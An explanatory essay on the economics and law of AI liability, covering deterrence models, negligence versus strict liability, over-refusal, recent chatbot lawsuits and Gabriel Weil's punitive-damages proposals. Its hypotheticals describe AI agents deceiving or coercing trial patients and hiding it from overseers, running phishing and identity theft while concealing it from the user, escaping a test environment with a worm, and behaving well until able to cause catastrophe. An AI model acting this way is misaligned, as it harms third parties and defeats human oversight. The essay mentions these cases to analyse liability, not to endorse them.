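# Overdeterrence in AI liability and its effect on safety investment

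## What liability is for, and what overdeterrence means

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It arises mostly through tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Besides compensating victims, liability gives companies a reason to prevent injuries, because a company that expects to pay for harm can save money by avoiding it. Overdeterrence happens when the expected payment leads a company to take more precaution, or do less of an activity, than is best for society. Underdeterrence happens when the expected payment is so low that a company skips precautions that are worth their cost to society.

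Both worries now apply to AI developers. Families have sued over suicides and medical advice, and legislators in the United States and Europe are debating how much developers should pay and for what. Critics of heavy liability expect it to lead developers to withdraw useful products, make their models refuse too many requests, or stop testing for dangers because a plaintiff's lawyer could later read the results. Others think developers pay for too little of the harm they risk. Both camps draw on the economics of accident law, most of which predates the AI industry.

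### Liability as a price on harm

Economists treat liability as a price. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, gives the standard model, for a product that may injure its buyer. Let c be the cost of making one unit before any spending on safety, s the safety spending per unit, r(s) the chance that the unit causes an injury, and L the loss from an injury in money. The full cost of the unit is

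P = c + s + r(s)L

Each extra dollar of safety lowers the risk by less than the dollar before it. P is therefore lowest at the level of spending s* where

1 = −r′(s*)L

which means that the last dollar of safety removes exactly one dollar of expected injury. A seller that must pay for every injury bears the whole of P, and so it picks s* out of self-interest.

Suppose a chatbot developer can spend up to $4 per user on safety, and each injury costs $1 million.

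| Safety spending per user | Injuries per million users | Expected harm per user | Spending plus harm | Developer's cost if it pays for one injury in five | Developer's cost if it pays triple for every injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $2.00 | $30.00 |
| $1 | 6 | $6.00 | $7.00 | $2.20 | $19.00 |
| $2 | 4 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $2.80 | $14.00 |
| $3 | 3.5 | $3.50 | $6.50 | $3.70 | $13.50 |
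| $4 | 3.2 | $3.20 | $7.20 | $4.64 | $13.60 |

Spending $2 on safety is best for society, and also for a developer that pays once for every injury. If the developer expects to pay for only one injury in five, its cheapest option is to spend nothing, which is underdeterrence. If it pays triple damages, it spends $3, and the third dollar prevents only 50 cents of harm. That is overdeterrence, but a mild case, because tripling the damages raised safety spending by only one dollar. The developer's total bill rose more, from $6 to $13.50 per user. A developer that cannot recover that much from its users may shut the service down, and most of the concern about overdeterrence in AI is about such decisions.

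Buyers who knew the risks exactly would count r(s)L as part of what they pay and choose the product with the lowest P, so sellers would supply s* with little need for courts. In practice, buyers know much less. Geistfeld's example is a defect that doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which users could take a very long time to notice from their own experience. People with good health insurance have a further reason to ignore the risk, because insurers do not ordinarily charge them more for buying dangerous things. The model also covers only buyers, but a thief could use an AI system to break into the bank account of someone who has never used it.

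### The liability rules

Under negligence, a developer pays only for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company whose researchers, while assessing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of machines. To win a negligence claim, their owners would have to show that a reasonable company would have contained the worm better. Judges and juries would consider expert opinion, industry practice and whether the company broke a safety statute. Complying with every regulation would help the company but would not usually be enough to clear it.

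Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. In another of van der Merwe and colleagues' cases, a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts. If the developer had tested thoroughly for this and found nothing, it would probably owe nothing in negligence, but it would owe the full loss under strict liability. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, after weighing the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the development of the most capable AI could conceivably qualify. They also note that courts rarely add activities to the list and typically decline to apply the rule to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object.

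Products liability, the law on harm from defective products, combines elements of both. It is strict for manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its intended design. An AI example might be a botched update that leaves some users without the chatbot's safety filter; the developer would pay even if its quality checks were excellent. For design defects, most American courts apply a test closer to negligence and ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that the chatbot designed the schedule she followed to come off her anti-seizure medication before she died. In a design-defect claim on those facts, a court would ask whether OpenAI could reasonably have built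 ChatGPT not to set doses, and what other users would have lost if it had.

Some payments go beyond compensation. Courts can award punitive damages, usually where the defendant knew of a risk and consciously disregarded it. A developer would be an obvious candidate if its own tests showed its companion chatbot encouraging self-harm in teenagers and it released the chatbot anyway to meet a launch date. Per-violation penalties don't require a guilty state of mind and may not require an injury. The legislature sets a sum for each breach, as several state bills on AI would do, and the court multiplies it by the number of breaches. At $1,000 for each conversation in which a chatbot failed to tell a child that it was not human, the penalty for two million conversations would be $2 billion, regardless of how many children, if any, were harmed.

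### Care and activity level

A developer can reduce the harm it causes by running a service more carefully or by running less of it. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell distinguished the two as care and activity level. He showed that negligence and strict liability can lead to the same level of care but very different levels of activity.

The table above shows why. Suppose courts set reasonable care at $2 per user. Under negligence, a developer that spends $2 owes no damages, and victims bear the $4 in injuries that happen anyway. Under strict liability, the developer still spends $2, because that is its cheapest option, but it also pays the $4. A careful developer under negligence therefore has no financial reason to ask whether the service is worth the remaining harm, and it may offer too much of it. Courts could in principle correct this by ruling that a company should have offered less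 of a service, but they seldom have the information to say how much less, so they mostly judge how the company ran it.

This would be a strong argument for strict liability if developers collected all the value their services create, but often they do not. People who use a free chatbot to catch a mistake in a prescription do not pay the developer, and neither do outside programmers who build on a model that a company has given away. Economists use the term "external benefit" for value that people receive without paying the company for it.

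A hypothetical service earns its developer 10 after the cost of due care, gives other people a benefit of 30, and still causes expected harm of 20. A second service is identical except that its benefit to other people is 5.

| | External benefit of 30 | External benefit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain to society | 10 + 30 − 20 = 20 | 10 + 5 − 20 = −5 |
| Developer's result under strict liability | 10 − 20 = −10, so it exits | 10 − 20 = −10, so it exits |
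| Developer's result under negligence | 10, so it stays | 10, so it stays |
| Best outcome for society | Stay | Exit |

Under each rule, the developer makes the same choice in both columns because it receives none of the external benefit. Strict liability prevents a gain of 20 in the first case and a loss of 5 in the second. Negligence produces the right result in the first case and the wrong one in the second.

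More generally, the better rule depends on the developer's earnings after due care (b), the external benefit (e) and the expected harm (h). Society gains from the service when b + e is greater than h. Under strict liability, the developer stays in the market only if b is greater than h, so a service that benefits society is withdrawn when h lies between b and b + e. Under negligence, a careful developer stays whenever b is above zero, so a service that does net harm remains when h is above b + e. With earnings of 10 and harm of 20, strict liability is better until e passes 10, after which negligence is better. Much of the disagreement over strict liability for AI is about the size of e, which is hard to measure.

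The example also assumes that the developer cannot raise its prices. Geistfeld points out that sellers build liability costs into their prices, and a developer that collected another 10 of the 30 would break even and could stay in the market. Exit is therefore a more serious concern for free services and freely released models than for expensive business software. Instead of withdrawing the service entirely, a developer could also exclude minors, medical questions, or whichever use brings the most claims.

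### How large damages should be

The developer that paid for one injury in five spent nothing on safety. If courts multiply each award by five, its expected bill again equals the harm, and it goes back to spending $2. In general, if p is the chance that a developer will have to pay for a harm h it causes, damages should be h/p, because the expected payment is then p × h/p = h. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in 1998 that courts should set punitive damages on this basis.

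For some AI harms, p is probably low. As van der Merwe and colleagues observe, a person who loses money to a thief with stolen login details may never learn that an AI system was involved. A victim who does must still trace the loss back to the developer through the thief, and perhaps through a firm that adapted the model. For other harms, p may be close to one. If a teenager dies and the conversations are still on the phone, the family can read them, and some law firms now specialise in such cases. A multiplier that suited the theft would overdeter for the death. With no multiplier, a developer has reason to spend its safety budget on the harms that leave a record, even if the untraceable ones do more damage.

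Existing law does not follow the formula. Punitive damages depend mainly on how badly the defendant behaved, and a per-violation penalty depends on the number of breaches, so either could be far above or below h/p. If courts also sometimes mistakenly make developers pay for injuries that the product did not cause, the expected payment can exceed the harm even without a multiplier.

The formula also fails when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages, because the part that nobody can collect does not deter it. Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a $50 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $500 million to society (0.5% of $100 billion) but only $5 million to the developer, which can lose no more than its $1 billion, so the developer does not buy it. Raising the damages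 to $1 trillion would not change that decision. This is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues want regulation alongside tort law. It also means that a company can be overdeterred and underdeterred at once, spending too much to avoid ordinary lawsuits and too little to avoid a catastrophe.

### Exit, over-refusal and not looking for risks

Ordinary caution prevents more harm than it costs everybody combined. The $2 of safety spending meets that standard, and so does closing the service whose external benefit is only 5. Withdrawing a product or service counts as overdeterrence only when the value lost is larger than the harm avoided, so a withdrawal under legal pressure is not evidence of overdeterrence until someone has estimated both.

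Over-refusal is the same problem at the scale of a single answer. The model withholds help that would have done more good than harm. A chatbot that declines to write a schedule for coming off epilepsy medication is arguably showing ordinary caution, but refusing to tell a patient that stopping such medication suddenly is dangerous would be over-refusal. Developers may lean toward over-refusal because a person injured by an answer may have a legal claim, while a person who needed an answer and did not get one almost never does.

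Another fear is that liability would lead to too little precaution because developers would stop looking for risks. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour creates documents. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents at a stage called discovery, and a memo describing a known danger can help a plaintiff win punitive damages. A developer could therefore lower its expected payments by testing less or writing less down. Unlike ordinary caution, this would not reduce the harm and could increase it. But a court can also treat a failure to test as negligence, which gives developers a reason to test. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could plausibly be liable for, among other things, releasing a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how easily an outsider can tell that a company did not look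 for risks.

### What developers face in December 2026

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent American test. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using Character.AI, an app for conversation with invented characters. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let much of the case go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it. A year earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had written that the most common answer to whether software is a product was no, except where it forms part of a physical object. Other courts need not follow the judge's ruling, which came at an early stage, when courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

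The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict, and the court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants, including Google, also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. Other developers learned that such claims can survive a first challenge, but they did not learn how much the claims cost to settle.

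*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after his suicide, is still pending. The parents rely on strict products liability, among other theories, and argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among the suits for coordination in California. In another of those suits, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the victim was the user's mother, whom he killed after long conversations with ChatGPT.

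Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the group, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from products liability and require the families to prove negligence. That question was still open at the start of December, as was whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers chatbots.

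State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed first, on 1 June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, so their cases concern what the company told the public as well as who was harmed. Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The states also cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They have therefore used a company's disclosures in a complaint against it, but this does not show that OpenAI or anyone else has disclosed less as a result.

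The largest figure so far comes from Oregon, which sued OpenAI on 17 November. The action is for $2.035 billion, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Oregon also wants OpenAI to adopt stronger safeguards, OPB reported in *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

In the European Union the change comes through legislation. The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and revised them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write the revised directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software as a product, a classification that OpenAI disputes in California. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that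 the directive will make a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, so a careful developer does not automatically pay for every injury.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue AI companies for fault, but the Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, spoke with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including who should be liable for harm when several companies contributed to one system. Recent incidents during testing, before any product was on sale, have intensified the debate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that lawmakers disagreed over whether to bring back separate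 AI liability rules.

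## The case that strict liability and heavy penalties will backfire

Most opponents of separate AI liability rules accept that a careless company should pay for the harm it causes. They object to strict liability, to fixed penalties, and to laws that treat harm done with AI more severely than the same harm done without it. They expect such rules to hurt the public more by depriving it of products than they help it by preventing injuries.

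### Innovation under limited liability

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, makes the broadest version of this argument in a series for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In the second part, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he argues that makers of innovative technologies have very often had limited exposure to tort suits. He says COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell towers and social media all had some kind of waiver. Software had much the same protection without a general statute, because tort law mostly deals with harm in the physical world, lawyers struggled to define careful programming, and users agreed to contracts in which the developer disclaimed responsibility. Ball regards software as the main source of American growth for at least two decades, and thinks tort liability could bring "that dynamism to a dramatic halt". People who share his view also point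 to suppliers that stopped selling materials for medical implants, doctors who order unneeded tests, and websites that delete lawful posts.

Ball doesn't think developers can just defend the status quo, because judges could extend strict liability to AI without new legislation. He would accept a regulator, or industry standards, in exchange for limits on liability. He would most like AI systems to negotiate contracts between developers and business customers, with generous terms for a florist and stricter ones for a hospital. Developers that took part would gain protection from tort claims. He leaves catastrophes out of this scheme, and concedes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them.

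The history is weaker evidence than it appears. Cars and most drugs developed under ordinary product liability, and Congress may have protected some technologies because people already valued them. The waivers also differ a lot. Section 230 covers what other people post, and American launch companies must still insure against injuring people on the ground. Ball also corrected the first part of his series, which had said that strict liability applies to design defects. The usual test is closer to negligence, so ordinary product liability is a smaller threat to developers than he first described.

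A reader called Cullen objected in the comments at Hyperdimensional that bystanders have no contract with the developer. If a careless developer owes nothing for injuring them, they bear a loss that the developer could have prevented more easily. Ball answered that safety advocates dwell on such cases at the expense of the risks that businesses face today, and that contracts can deal with some of them. He also predicted that lawyers would stretch any liability for catastrophes to cover ordinary events, and said that leaving highly technical questions to judges and juries was "no way to run a civilization". But he agreed that contracts would miss some harms to strangers, so his proposal still needs a tort rule for those.

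### Small developers and young users

*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, focuses more on laws that single out AI. Its main example is the Colorado AI Act, which as enacted required companies to avoid algorithmic discrimination when they use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A company that complied would gain only a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. Lyons points out that an applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. If only the algorithm brings extra liability, an employer has a reason to keep the manager, even where the algorithm discriminates less and is easier to test.

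Lyons also expects these laws to favour large firms over start-ups and nonprofits, because large firms can more easily afford audits, lawyers and insurance. If these cost $1 million a year, a start-up with 10,000 customers pays $100 per customer, while a company with 10 million pays 10 cents. Damages, however, tend to rise with the number of customers. The start-up has a thousandth as many, so it should expect roughly a thousandth of the injuries, and if it is judgment-proof it will not pay for all of those. Lyons's argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory audits and frequent lawsuits than against compensation itself, which he does not oppose. He praises a Utah law that prevents companies from escaping consumer protection rules by blaming their AI.

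The nonprofit Public Knowledge, which campaigns on internet policy, has similar worries about bills introduced in response to the teenage suicides. Its *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* covers four of these bills.

| Bill | Provisions at issue | Public Knowledge's objection |
|---|---|---|
| New York S 5668 | Age verification, parental consent for companion chatbots, and strict liability if a minor self-harms after a company fails to follow safety measures | Broad age restrictions would keep both children and adults from valuable forms of expression |
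| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Developers must prove that they used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed; deployers are liable only for unauthorized changes or intentional misuse | Open-source developers have little control over how others use their models and often cannot afford to defend a suit |
| GUARD Act (federal) | A ban on AI companions for minors, with age verification and criminal penalties | The definition covers nearly every chatbot, and companies could leave their products unsafe for adults |
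| California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed | A ban for under-18s unless the company could ensure that the chatbot would not have harmful conversations | Minors could lose access to AI altogether |

Most of these objections are about access. Public Knowledge, for instance, opposes the New York bill's broad age limits but makes no separate case against strict liability. Its complaint about the AI LEAD Act does concern liability. It argues that OpenAI, then worth $500 billion, could treat an occasional wrongful-death suit as a nuisance, while a few engineers who give a model away would face the same legal exposure without insurance and might decide not to release it. Public Knowledge warns that these engineers could be strictly liable even for uses they could not foresee. By its own account, though, the bill lets a developer escape liability for its design by proving that no reasonable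 alternative existed, although a small team would have difficulty paying for that proof.

Public Knowledge wants companies that deploy chatbots to be held responsible for harm to users of any age, and thinks existing product liability law may already do this. It also approves of Character.AI's decision, after the *Garcia* suit, to move minors to a more restrictive model. The company later ended open-ended chats for under-18s but kept creative features such as story-writing, so it narrowed its product under legal pressure without leaving the market.

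### The economic argument

The first economic argument is that strict liability can drive out worthwhile services because developers collect too little of their value. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of childhood vaccines, which also protect unvaccinated people. Makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two lawsuits a year between 1978 and 1980, and 217 a year between 1985 and 1987. Product liability raised the vaccine's price twenty-fold, more than a million fewer preschool children received it, and the vaccine became no safer.

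Congress responded with a federal compensation scheme that protected the supply of vaccines and still compensated injured children. This suggests that external benefits can justify public money as well as lower liability. The argument also requires an estimate of external harm, because a free open model that helps programmers may also help fraudsters.

Hindsight can raise a developer's expected payments further. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi describes an experiment in which some participants decided in advance whether a railway company should take a risk, and others judged its decision after an accident. Potential jurors who decided in advance favoured taking the risk, but those who knew about the accident thought the same decision reckless and awarded punitive damages. Judges were more consistent. Viscusi (2001) studied almost 500 people eligible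 for jury service and found that they made particularly large errors in applying negligence rules when an accident was unlikely but very costly, as a major AI accident might be.

These were experiments, and in a real trial the company's lawyers and witnesses can explain how things looked at the time. Hastie and Viscusi defended their work on juries and hindsight against a critic who called it "a failure of a social science case for change". Even if the bias is large, it is mainly an argument against negligence and punitive damages, because under strict liability a jury can award compensation without deciding what the company should have foreseen. Someone worried mostly about hindsight might well prefer strict liability with a cap on punitive damages.

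New risks may also attract more blame than familiar ones. Viscusi asked state judges to choose, on behalf of a drug company, between two drugs for use in medical scans. Old Drug killed ten patients per million. The best estimate for New Drug was about seven per million, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to twenty. Even so, 57% of the judges chose Old Drug, explaining that companies get less blame for well-known hazards. An AI triage tool that missed fewer emergencies than nurses do, but different ones, would be in the same position as New Drug.

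The judges were saying what they would market, not giving a verdict. Viscusi (1999) studied almost 100 judges and found that their biases largely did not affect their attitudes to judicial decisions about risk, although aversion to uncertain risks was one of the exceptions. Viscusi and Michael Moore also found higher liability costs, relative to sales, in industries with rapid technological change. This fits a bias against novelty, but new products may simply injure more people until their makers learn to fix them. Giving the decision to a regulator might not help much. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser find a strong aversion to uncertain risks at the US Food and Drug Administration. They think that when two drugs have the same expected risk, a regulator should favor the one whose risk is more uncertain, because it can learn more from it.

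Legal costs fall on careful companies as well as careless ones. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over Copper-7, a contraceptive device. According to Viscusi, it then discontinued the product, which had annual sales of only $11 million. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that it takes about a dollar of legal expenses to get a dollar to a victim. They give the example of a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of expected harm. If the buyer and the manufacturer each expect 40 cents in legal costs, the widget effectively costs $11.80. Someone who values it at $11.50 will not buy it, even though its value to them exceeds the production cost and expected harm by 50 cents. Polinsky and Shavell also fault other critics of liability for counting every price rise or withdrawal as a loss, since a higher price that reflects only the expected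 harm gives buyers accurate information.

Cullen replied to Ball at Hyperdimensional that litigation costs also make it harder for an injured person to sue, and probably hurt that person more than the developer. If most victims give up, the developer's expected payments could be lower than the harm it causes, even after adding its own legal bills. Cullen would rather make lawsuits cheaper than abolish liability for negligence, and hopes that AI lawyers will help. Nobody yet knows whether AI developers save more from the claims that victims never bring than they spend defending the ones that victims do bring.

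### Do widely sold products need liability?

Polinsky and Shavell would doubt the value of product liability for many products even if juries made no mistakes. They think makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to be careful. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration, which may not have been the cars' fault. Regulators also watch popular products more closely. The benefit of liability is therefore only the safety it adds to what customers and regulators already achieve.

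Researchers could not detect any added safety from liability in three industries that have been reviewed, which make small aircraft, motor vehicles and childhood vaccines. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate, which was already falling, fell more slowly than before. John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on American motor vehicle deaths between 1950 and 1988.

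Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, think this evidence is far too thin and that Polinsky and Shavell did not test markets and regulators as severely as they tested liability. Customers can take years to notice a danger. Defective Firestone tires, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths before their recall. Lawsuits also uncover facts that journalists and regulators then use, so without lawsuits, pressure from markets and regulators might weaken. In interviews from the early 1980s, executives at large firms said liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although they found its signals vague.

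They also dispute the claim that insurance already compensates most victims. In their example, defective brakes cause a crash that costs a driver $100,000, of which insurance covers $30,000. He settles for $60,000 and keeps $30,000 after paying his lawyer and reimbursing his insurer. The lawsuit reduces his uncovered loss from $70,000 to $40,000.

The critics' best objection is that the studies measured the wrong change. The studies looked for safety gains after American courts moved from negligence to a stricter rule for defective products in the 1960s and 1970s, so they don't show how safe products would be with no liability at all. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, reply that if negligence had made companies safer, a stricter rule should have made them safer still. Shavell's own result about equal levels of care under the two rules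 gives a reason to doubt this. Polinsky and Shavell respond that courts overlook some worthwhile precautions under negligence, so strict liability should have added at least those. They also say they never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products, and that their critics ignored legal costs and cited no study in which liability had reduced accidents. The exchange leaves the case for strict liability over negligence looking weak for widely sold products, but it weakens the case for negligence itself much less.

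Popular chatbots fit part of Polinsky and Shavell's description, because they have a huge number of users and newspapers report their failures prominently. But no American agency certifies chatbots the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure is weak when harm is rare or hard to trace. They also consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers, since a company does not lose those people as customers. Exxon's revenue, for example, rose in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability therefore apply better to a suit like *Raine*, in which the victim used ChatGPT himself, than to *First County Bank*, in which the victim was the user's mother.

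## The case that AI developers face too little liability

The most detailed argument for heavier liability comes from Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law Center and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) shares Polinsky and Shavell's view that liability matters most when the victims are strangers rather than customers. He expects developers to spend too little on protecting strangers unless the law makes them pay for the harm they cause, and he thinks negligence law does so too rarely.

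### What negligence misses

Courts tend to ask narrow questions about reasonable care. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting. They don't ask whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI cases the same way, asking whether the developer used established safety techniques but probably not whether anyone should have released such a powerful system when so little was known about controlling it.

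Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a developer that does all the standard testing before releasing a model. A criminal then gets around the model's safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. His conclusion is doubtful if the engineers knew this, because a jury could easily find that the company was careless to rely on safeguards it expected to fail. It is more plausible if the engineers had no better safeguard to use.

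Victims also have to prove which precaution the developer missed. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to identify a specific step that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, would let them recover from the developer by proving that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that depend on a state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had the same intent the court would infer from a human who did the same thing, unless the developer showed otherwise.

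A rule that holds developers liable only when their AI agents fail to behave as a careful person would is less severe than strict liability for all harm. It resembles the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' torts.

Proof may be less of an obstacle than Weil suggests. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who says a court can infer fault without examining the software when a self-driving car runs a red light. This inference works well when everyone agrees on what the system should have done. It would help the phishing agent's victims show that something went wrong, but they might still have trouble showing that the developer could have prevented it.

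Weil also objects that negligence gives developers too little incentive to do safety research. In the earlier example, a chatbot developer that spent $2 per user on safety met the standard of care and left victims with $4 of expected harm per user. Suppose it has 10 million users and could discover a technique that halves the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the discovery would save it $20 million. Under negligence, it would save nothing and might raise the standard that courts expect it to meet. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers this incentive a major advantage of strict liability, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. But rivals can copy safety research, and Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that developers would still do too little of it without subsidies or prizes.

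### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem. Weil's solution is to charge for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would give each patient another $20 million in punitive damages, so the companies responsible pay for the whole risk.

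The reasoning extends the h/p formula to a harm that has not happened. Let N be the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, and p the chance that the system causes a smaller accident that reveals the danger. If a court awards N/p after that accident, the developer's expected payment is N.

For example, a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm has an N of $100 million. If the chance of a revealing accident is 1 in 50, the award in that accident should be $5 billion.

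Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a fuller version, which sets the punitive damages S for each plaintiff:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total harm the developer could practically pay for. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's type of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halved the injuries would also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they would cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP across all the injuries. Suppose half the expected harm in the drug trial came from deception, with an EP of 1, and half from arithmetic mistakes about doses, with an EP of 0.2. The deceived patients would then get five-sixths of the punitive damages, and developers would have more reason to work on preventing deception than on preventing arithmetic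 mistakes.

This version produces the $5 billion award only if CT is the harm the developer should have expected in advance. Weil defines CT that way, but he also writes that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system has actually done. A 1-in-50 chance of a $10 million accident is an expected harm of $200,000. If that is CT, patients who lost $10 million would recover 50 times N, or $5 billion. If CT is instead the $10 million they lost, they would recover only N, or $100 million. The developer would pay that one time in fifty, so its expected payment would be $2 million for a $100 million risk. The $2 billion award in Weil's own example is likewise large enough only if the accident was certain to happen.

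Measuring CT in advance also prevents developers from gaining much by hiding the problem. If a developer made revealing accidents ten times rarer without making the catastrophe less likely, the award would rise from $5 billion to $50 billion and the expected payment would stay at $100 million. This safeguard fails when the developer cannot pay the award. The table below assumes the same $10 trillion catastrophe and a developer that can pay at most $50 billion.

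| Revealing accidents per catastrophe | Chance of a revealing accident | Award needed | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 50 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $50 million |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $5 million |

Weil acknowledges this limit. He calculates that 1,000 "warning shots" per catastrophe would let courts deal with harms 1,000 times larger than anyone can insure, and that ten would probably be too few. The proposal is therefore weakest for an AI system that behaves well until it can do great damage, the kind that worries many safety researchers most.

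In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil conceded that companies might try to eliminate the warning shots "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". He relies on the fraction EP/EA to prevent this, but it only compares one injury with another. If precautions against every kind of small accident leave the catastrophic risk almost unchanged, EP/EA can still be 1, and the formula would give all of those injuries the same weight.

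### Who would estimate the risk?

Under Weil's proposal, juries would estimate N with the help of expert witnesses. N should match what a reasonable person, with the information the developer had or should have had, would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system. Weil suggests that testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research could examine particular routes to a catastrophe, estimating the chance that the model could follow each one and the chance that it would if it could. The total expected harm from these routes would be a minimum for N, since the testers would miss some others.

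The estimates could differ widely. If one expert puts the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the award after a 1-in-50 accident would be either $500 billion or $500 million. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a regulator has to make it earlier and with less information. A jury can at least see how the system failed. But Weil also wants the jury to disregard the fact that the accident happened when it estimates the probabilities, since the developer could not have known that it would. Juries setting punitive damages would therefore face the problem of hindsight, which strict liability avoids for ordinary compensation.

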